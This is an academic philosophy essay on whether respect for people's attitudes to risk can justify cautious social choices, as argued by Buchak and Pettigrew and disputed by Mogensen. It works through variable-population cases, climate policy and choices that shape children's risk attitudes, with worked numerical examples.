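Buchak thinks we should take only the risks that no one could reasonably reject. This idea closely resembles T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which right and wrong depend on which principles we can justify to each person rather than on which acts produce the best results overall. Mogensen thinks the Risk Principle fits well in a theory like this, which gives respect for persons an independent role.

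The principle also resembles familiar objections to paternalism. On an account Mogensen takes from the philosopher Daniel Groll, you are paternalistic if you act for someone's sake without treating their will as authoritative about what to do for them. Choosing for Afryea by your own risk attitude fits this description. Many philosophers would not call it paternalism, because they reserve the word for cases where you think the other person is bad at looking after their own interests, and you may think Afryea's attitude is no less reasonable than yours. Mogensen replies that the core of the wrong remains, and that overruling somebody is even harder to justify if you don't claim to know better.

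Thoma's doubt about deference is especially serious for consequentialists. Suppose a patient would rather lose two years of life for certain than face a 10% chance of losing 18, but a doctor chooses the gamble and the patient loses nothing. On Buchak's account of risk attitudes, the patient got everything they wanted. If people also value some chances for their own sake, as Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold, the doctor deprived the patient of something they cared about. A consequentialist could then have a reason to defer, but would have to give up Buchak's account.

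Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a case with the same structure. One policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. The other gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, and gives Bob a 2% chance of the small benefit. Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy, but the two policies have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find four plausible claims that cannot all be true here:

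- People's preferences about risk reflect what is in their best interest.
- Ann and Bob have these preferences, which REU allows.
- A policy is better if it is in the best interest of everyone it affects.
- An impartial policymaker regards two policies as equally good if they have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits.

They would give up the claim about interests. Ann may rationally prefer the safe policy even if it isn't better for her. If so, a policymaker who wants to serve her interests has little reason to follow her risk attitude, except perhaps as her legal proxy or elected representative. They support this by asking whether a policymaker could make somebody else worse off to give Ann and Bob the policy they prefer. This seems hard to justify to that person, when the pattern of benefits would be the same either way.

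One could instead question the last claim, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh call outcome impartiality. Under a weaker requirement, prospect impartiality, two policies are equally good if they distribute the same individual prospects, no matter who gets which. This requirement does not apply to the case of Ann and Bob, because Ann has a certain benefit under the first policy and no one does under the second. A defender of ex ante aggregation can therefore accept prospect impartiality and still prefer the first policy. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find both requirements plausible and point out that they are compatible, so accepting prospect impartiality is not in itself a reason to reject outcome impartiality.

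Buchak may be moving towards their view of interests. According to Thoma, Buchak and Nebel have developed an account on which, whatever a person's own risk attitude, it is indeterminate which of two gambles is better for them if different reasonable risk attitudes would favour different gambles. Consequentialists would then have no reason to favour F, and the only ground for it would be respect for Afryea's and Beom-seok's wishes, which is close to Mogensen's own conclusion. The remaining disagreement is over how much weight such wishes have if they do not match a person's interests.

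### Pettigrew's reply

Mogensen's objection is that a rule cannot permit E if it is justified by respect for the risk attitudes of the people affected. Pettigrew's rule does permit E, since the totals are the same whatever risk function the group ends up with. Mogensen does not claim that choosing E is wrong, which would assume that consequentialism is false. His published claim is still stronger than the one in the working paper, where he said only that such a rule cannot require a choice that everyone affected would reject, as ex post aggregation does in the coin flip.

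Pettigrew accepted in 2022 that his rule can go against a unanimous preference. He noted that expected utility can too if people disagree about probabilities, as John Broome pointed out in 1987. Suppose one person is 90% sure that the stock market will rise, and another is 90% sure that it won't. Both would prefer a bet that pays 5 to whoever is right over a guaranteed 3 each, although the bet is sure to produce less in total. This shows that utilitarians need not always follow a unanimous preference, but it doesn't answer the conditional objection.

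In a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. He first addresses the objection that a consequentialist who cares about justifying decisions to people must value something besides their welfare. Suppose we are choosing for Asa and Bea between a certain total welfare of 2 and a gamble that yields a total of 5 if the FTSE 100 index rises and 0 if it doesn't. Asa thinks a rise is 50% likely, so for her the gamble has an expected total of 2.5. Bea has the same evidence but thinks a rise is 25% likely, so for her the expected total is 1.25. If both views are rational, utilitarianism does not determine which probabilities to use, because it specifies the end and not how to pursue it under uncertainty. We could reasonably use probabilities that we can justify to both of them and still judge outcomes only by total welfare.

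Pettigrew says the same about risk. Suppose Asa and Bea agree that the chance is 50%, but Bea is cautious enough to refuse the gamble. Utilitarianism does not specify whose attitude to use, so we can choose based on what is justifiable without conflicting with it.

Pettigrew then turns to the charge that his rule violates the ideal behind it. Asa and Bea are now both cautious, and can have either 2 each or a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each prefers the sure thing, but the gamble has the higher total, 5 to 4, however the index moves. Pettigrew accepts that a utilitarian must choose the gamble. He argues that we primarily have to justify to Asa and Bea the choice of probabilities and risk function, not the decision that follows from them. If they object that they both preferred the sure thing, we can answer that they faced a different problem, because each was considering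 only their own welfare. This is surprising, but Pettigrew thinks "that's just the way things have to shake out" if rationality is permissive.

In the published paper, Mogensen answers both points. If consequentialism says that moral reasons come only from the pursuit of good outcomes, and this pursuit does not favour any reasonable risk function over the others, then a consequentialist has no moral reason to favour one. A requirement to use other people's risk function must come from something other than the pursuit of good outcomes. Mogensen also doubts that a convincing ideal of respect could govern which risk function we use but not which option we choose. Someone who chose E could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that it maximises the risk-weighted value of total welfare under the risk function they share. But F does too, and E would also maximise it under any other risk function, so defending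 E this way shows no particular concern for theirs.

Pettigrew is right that a utilitarian can ask which risk function is justifiable without treating justifiability as an extra good, but this does not create an obligation. If utilitarianism does not specify a risk function, a total utilitarian may use any reasonable one, including their own, and ignoring everyone else's is not a mistake by utilitarian standards. The argument from other people's attitudes therefore works only against total utilitarians who also accept a separate duty of respect.

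Mogensen has the better case on what respect requires. Pettigrew's example is easier for him than the choice between E and F, because he can tell Asa and Bea that the gamble produces more welfare, which nobody can say of E. To secure F, Pettigrew could add a rule that follows a unanimous preference whenever the totals are equal. But if E gave each person an extra 0.005 units of welfare whichever ticket came up, both would still prefer F, and ex post aggregation would require E for that tiny gain. People presumably want a say in the risk function because it affects which risks they run, but it has no effect on them here.

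### Other routes to caution

In 2017, Buchak set out her own way of moving from one person to many. You choose for a society from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which of its members you are and with an equal chance of being each of them. Positions in society are then like the possible outcomes of a gamble, and caution leads you to give extra weight to the worse off. This method does not favour F either. From behind the veil, E and F both offer a 55% chance of at least $1 million, including a 5% chance of $5 million, so you would be indifferent between them. Nebel shows that the veil can even favour an option that every person would reject and, in other cases, one that is worse in every state. He thinks this casts doubt on Buchak's use of the veil without refuting REU itself.

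In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticises a different part of this step, the assumption of equal chances. To calculate the odds of ending up in a given social class, the choosers must know how large each class would be under every principle they consider. This depends on wages, tastes and technology, among other things, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know it. Buchak has replied that such knowledge would not bias the choosers, so there is no reason to withhold it. Weithman answers that a principle chosen using knowledge of one society's particular features could not serve as a standard for criticising those features. He limits his objection to John Rawls's question of which principles should govern a society's basic institutions, and accepts that Buchak's framework may suit more specific problems such as climate policy.

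Anyone who isn't a consequentialist can still use ex ante aggregation, but this would not help Pettigrew, since his argument addresses total utilitarians. This first objection has much less force against Buchak's case for climate precaution. In her model, all future people suffer from drastic warming together or escape it together, and she gives them all the same cautious risk function. For future people, ex ante and ex post aggregation therefore both favour the precautionary policy. But this assumes that the same people will be born under either policy.

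## When it is uncertain who will exist

Any policy that changes how people live will change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Mogensen's main objection is that ex ante aggregation, which respect for risk attitudes supports, fails when the population can vary in this way.

A person's REU weights each step up from the lowest level of welfare they might have. Suppose Csaba will have a welfare of 6 if a coin lands heads and will never exist if it lands tails. On the view Mogensen shares with Broome, Csaba has no level of welfare if the coin lands tails, so we cannot tell whether heads is a step up or a step down. His REU is undefined, and so is any total that includes it. Mogensen quotes the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who call individual assessments of a prospect "meaningless if the person is not alive in all possible states".

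Csaba's expected welfare is undefined for the same reason, but a total utilitarian who maximises expected utility can use the expectation of total welfare instead. This gives the same result in a fixed population and still works when the population varies, because it requires only the total welfare of the people who exist in each outcome. A risk-avoidant chooser can also work from these totals, but that is ex post aggregation, which permits gamble E even though Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F.

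This problem arises only when a single option leaves open who will exist. If one policy would certainly produce one set of people and another policy an entirely different set, each person has a defined REU under the policy that creates them, and we can compare the two totals. But then nobody could prefer one policy to the other. Choices about the far future involve both problems.

### Counting only people who are certain to exist

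One response is to apply the ideal of respect only to people who will exist whatever happens. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable. Scanlon regards justifiability to each person as only part of morality, and our reasons to care about people who may never exist could belong to a more impersonal part.

The non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, supports this division. Suppose we bring about a population whose lives are worth living but much worse than those other people would have had. Nobody in that population can complain that we should have chosen differently, because they would then never have existed. Nor can we owe anything to the people who never came to exist. So if the choice was wrong, it was not because we violated a duty to a particular person.

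The drawback is that hardly anyone who might live in the far future is certain to exist, so respect for risk attitudes would have almost no bearing on it. The philosopher Rahul Kumar objects to the division because we normally think that what we owe to particular people takes priority over our other reasons, which would wrongly give people alive now absolute priority over future people. Mogensen replies that we may be wrong about how the two kinds of reason compare. This is a real concession for a contractualist, and some philosophers, including Kumar and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, have instead tried to solve the non-identity problem within contractualism.

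Even this limited form of respect can conflict with Pettigrew's method. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) opens with an example in which Bob is certain to exist and Ann is not. The figures below assume that the example's two states are equally likely.

| Option | Ann, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Ann, state 2 | Bob, state 2 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
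| f | 1 | 1 | does not exist | 7 | 2 or 7 |
| g | 1 | 9 | does not exist | 1 | 10 or 1 |

The choice affects only Bob, and he should prefer g whatever his attitude to risk, because an even chance of 9 or 1 is better than an even chance of 7 or 1. But a chooser who applies a risk function to the totals will prefer f if that function is more cautious than r(p) = p². At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, f scores 2.83 and g scores 2.5. The paper then derives expected total utilitarianism from a set of conditions, and the central condition concerns only people who are certain to exist. Anyone who accepts all the conditions must therefore give up risk avoidance about total welfare.

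### Giving non-existence a welfare of zero

Nils Holtug, Melinda Roberts, and Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert have defended the view that people have zero welfare in outcomes where they never exist. Everyone's REU would then be defined, which Mogensen accepts would undermine his argument. But he finds it incredible that non-existent people have a level of welfare. He compares this to saying that they have a height or weight or, borrowing an example from Broome, that logic has a temperature.

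A weaker claim might be enough. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, follow Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz in holding that a life can be better for the person living it than never existing, even though never existing would not have been worse for them, since there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. When we choose for possible people, we can adopt in advance the judgement they would make if they existed. Non-existence then gets the same value as a life its owner would be indifferent about having, which is zero on this scale. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think this is coherent, so Mogensen's incredulity doesn't settle the question.

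Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reject the approach because it can require you to give possible people equal chances of existing. Suppose that either Jane or Kathy will exist, each would have a welfare of 70, and you can set the probabilities. It shouldn't matter how you set them. But if non-existence counts as zero and we give priority to people with worse prospects, you must give Jane and Kathy equal chances. You may even have to give Kathy some chance of existing when Jane's life would be slightly better. They argue that if Kathy never exists, nobody has wronged her.

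Adding up risk-weighted prospects leads to the opposite mistake. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of existing is worth 17.5 to each woman, or 35 in total, while making either one's existence certain is worth 70. The total doubles, even though exactly one person exists either way, with a welfare of 70.

Risk avoidance also makes the zero rule give possible bad lives far more weight than possible good ones. In an invented example, someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a life at +10, who otherwise never exists, contributes 0.001² × 10 = 0.00001. Someone with the same chance of a life at −10 contributes −10 + 0.999² × 10, or about −0.02. The possible bad life counts about 2,000 times as much as the possible good one, though the two would cancel out in expected utility. If the chance is one in a million, the ratio is about two million to one. Any given person's chance of existing in the far future is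 far smaller still, so good lives would count for almost nothing unless bad ones were nearly impossible. The zero rule would make respect for risk attitudes relevant to the far future again, but it would favour extinction much more strongly than Pettigrew's model does.

### Gambles G and H

A third approach is to evaluate people's prospects on the assumption that they exist. Mogensen formulates it as the Variable Population Risk Principle. For each population that might exist, we calculate every member's REU given that this population exists, and add up the results. We then treat these sums as the possible outcomes of a gamble and calculate its REU. If only one population is possible, the principle is equivalent to ordinary ex ante aggregation.

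Mogensen's counterexample, which he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson, has three equally likely states and three people, each with the risk function r(p) = p². A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

| State | Afryea (G and H) | Beom-seok (G and H) | Csaba under G | Csaba under H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 4 | – | 0 | 0 |
| S₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S₃ | 0 | 10 | – | 1 |

G and H differ only in S₃, where Csaba has a life worth living under H but does not exist under G. It would be very strange to prefer G because it is easier to justify to these three people.

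Under G, each state has a different population, so nobody's welfare is uncertain once we know which population exists. The sums are 4, 10 and 10, and the score is 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67.

Under H, all three people exist in both S₂ and S₃, so the principle treats these states together. Given that one of them occurs, Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to her. Beom-seok's prospect is also worth 2.5, and Csaba's is worth 0.25. These values sum to 5.25, so H scores only 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56.

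Csaba's extra life lowers the score because it changes how the principle counts the other two people's welfare. One of them gets 10 in S₂ and the other gets 10 in S₃. The principle counts the full 10 in each state while the populations differ, but once Csaba's existence makes them the same, it counts two risky prospects that are together worth 5. To make up for this, his life in S₃ would need a welfare level of 20, twice anyone else's. Applying the risk function directly to total welfare gives the sensible order, with 6.78 for H.

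One could say that H is worse because Csaba's low welfare adds inequality. Mogensen answers that this would be an impersonal objection, and it is hard to see how it could reflect a concern to justify our choice to each possible person.

Mogensen attributes the error to confusing states with events. In decision theory, a state settles everything the chooser cares about. An event is a set of states, so it can leave some of these things open. The existence of a particular population is an event, because its members' welfare may still be uncertain.

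The distinction affects REU but not expected utility. Suppose a gamble pays 0, 6 or 12 with equal probability. Its expected utility is 6, whether or not we first replace the two lower results with their average, 3. With r(p) = p², its REU is 3.33, but this falls to 2.67 if we first replace the two lower results with their own risk-weighted value, 1.5. Buchak's theory therefore requires us to calculate from final outcomes, but the Variable Population Risk Principle does not.

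### Could another principle do better?

The example refutes one principle. Mogensen concludes more generally that there is no acceptable principle "of which I know", but he does not prove that none is possible.

A rule that passes his test is easy to find. We could calculate each person's REU given that they exist, multiply it by their probability of existing, and add up the results. This never applies a risk function to values that are already risk-weighted. It correctly ranks H (4.22) above G (4.11), and it agrees with ex ante aggregation when the population is fixed. But it fails in a simpler case. Suppose Csaba has an even chance of existing at a level of 10, which contributes 5. If we add a life at a level of 1 in the state where he would not have existed, his contribution falls to 3.25. The rule counts the added life as a loss because it is worse than his other possible life, even though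 he would otherwise not have existed in that state.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove a more general result. They take a group that includes everyone who might exist, and consider the prospect of being a randomly chosen member of it, including the chance of not existing. They show that, given three conditions on fairness and individual prospects, society must rank options in the same order as these combined prospects. Instead of expected utility, the theorem assumes only that two prospects keep their order when we mix both with the same chance of non-existence. Any ranking of ordinary prospects, including Buchak's, can be extended to meet this requirement.

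So someone who accepts REU can handle variable populations consistently, but not in the way Mogensen is looking for. Like Buchak's veil of ignorance, the available method ranks E and F equally, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings can conflict with what is better for everyone. It also uses the same ranking of prospects for every individual, so it can't reflect differences in their risk attitudes.

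The results for variable populations depend on how we compare existence with non-existence, and two of the methods they give as examples handle G and H badly. The first evaluates the combined prospect on the assumption that the person exists, which leads to a kind of average utilitarianism. With r(p) = p², it ranks G above H, by 1.22 to 1.05. The second treats non-existence as incomparable with any life, so it cannot rank two options unless they have the same expected population size, and it leaves G and H unranked.

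Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey propose that we evaluate each outcome by considering only the people who exist in it, both how well their lives go and how good their prospects were given that they would exist. John Harsanyi, whose work all these theories build on, seems to have defended a related idea in a letter that Yew-Kwang Ng published in 1983, according to *Ex Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023). Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's view handles Jane and Kathy well, but it assumes expected utility and a fixed number of people, so it would have to be changed substantially before it could answer Mogensen. Voorhoeve's *Equality for Prospective People* (2021) also uses expected well-being conditional on existence. In *Priority, not equality, for possible people* (2017), Nebel rejects Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's 2016 proposal and sketches an alternative that gives priority to the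 worse off instead of valuing equality.

### Does the objection reach climate policy?

Buchak's climate example treats future people as one fixed group. In reality, both the policy and the warming would affect who is born.

Mogensen's main objection would not apply if the choice of policy were the only thing that affected who will exist. Judged by the cautious risk function, everyone born under the precautionary policy would have a better prospect than anyone born under the industrious one, so precaution would still rank higher if the number of people were the same. But nobody would be better off under it, so the reason for choosing it could not be that future people would want us to.

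The argument from respect faces a more serious problem if warming also determines who is born. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey describe a case in which one generation will exist if the Earth warms by three degrees and a different one if it warms by two. Given that they exist, the members of each generation face no risk from this uncertainty. If the same is true in Buchak's example, the people born after drastic warming were certain to suffer it if they existed at all, and the others were certain to escape it. No future person faces a gamble between the two outcomes, so there is nobody whose attitude to that gamble we could respect. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey still recommend helping the generation that would be worse off, but their reason is that its prospects are worse.

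Buchak's conclusion still has better support than the extinction argument. Her horizon is about 200 years, and some of the people whom warming will harm, such as today's children, already exist. Respect for them can justify some precaution, but not giving decisive weight to the attitudes of the much larger number who may or may not be born, as her argument for the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle does. Mogensen also does not rule out that a policymaker could apply a cautious risk function to total welfare for some other reason.

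### Choices that shape risk attitudes

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise a different problem, which arises even when everyone's REU is defined. Our choices affect which attitudes to risk will exist. They describe two choices about having a child. In "Earlier or Later?", a child born in your turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk-avoidant. A different child, born in your stable thirties, would be sure of a merely satisfied life and would grow up risk-seeking. In "City or Suburb?", the child has an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life wherever you live. The suburb is slightly more pleasant, but a child would grow up risk-avoidant there and risk-seeking in the city.

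Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe these lives only in words. The table adds numbers for illustration, with r(p) = p² for the risk-avoidant child and r(p) = √p for the risk-seeking one.

| Option | Child's attitude | Possible welfare | REU with r(p) = p² | REU with r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Risk-avoidant | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |
| Later | Risk-seeking | 2 for certain | 2 | 2 |
| Suburb | Risk-avoidant | 11 or −9 | −4 | 5.1 |
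| City | Risk-seeking | 10 or −10 | −5 | 4.1 |

If you have the child earlier, the child will be risk-avoidant, and by that attitude you should have waited, but if you wait, you will have a child who likes risk and by whose attitude you should have gone ahead. So either choice is wrong, and you can't work out what you ought to choose without first knowing what you will choose. It is also odd that having a child with a guaranteed satisfied life should be wrong merely because that child will like risk.

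A natural fix is to judge each option by the risk attitude that would exist if you took it. Krister Bykvist has defended a similar rule for choices that change a person's own desires. Under this fix, waiting is better in the first case, with a score of 2 against −5. But in the second case you must move to the city, which scores 4.1 against −4, even though the child's possible lives there are slightly worse and have the same probabilities. The fix also makes you switch risk functions within a single decision, which REU forbids.

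These cases are more damaging to Pettigrew than to Buchak. When we don't know people's attitudes, Buchak's default applies the same cautious function to every option, which ranks the suburb above the city. She faces the problem only if we can predict how our choice will shape people's attitudes, because her principle then requires us to defer to those attitudes.

Pettigrew acknowledges that the four futures in his model would contain different people, and that it is hard to combine their attitudes. But he thinks that if you would reject a risky option on behalf of each possible population taken alone, you should certainly reject it when you don't know which of them will exist. Since most people today are risk-avoidant, he expects every possible population to include many risk-avoidant people.

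Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be risk-avoidant overall, and point out that their puzzles return if some are more risk-avoidant than others. In Pettigrew's model, these differences may matter less than Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest. For example, populations with exponents of 1.6 and 2 would both favour the Quiet End Foundation.

But none of these populations faces the whole gamble that this agreement concerns. The people of the long happy future would not exist in the long miserable one, so its misery is not a risk to them. They may well be cautious about their own lives, but we need a further argument to show that their caution should govern a gamble in which other people would lose.
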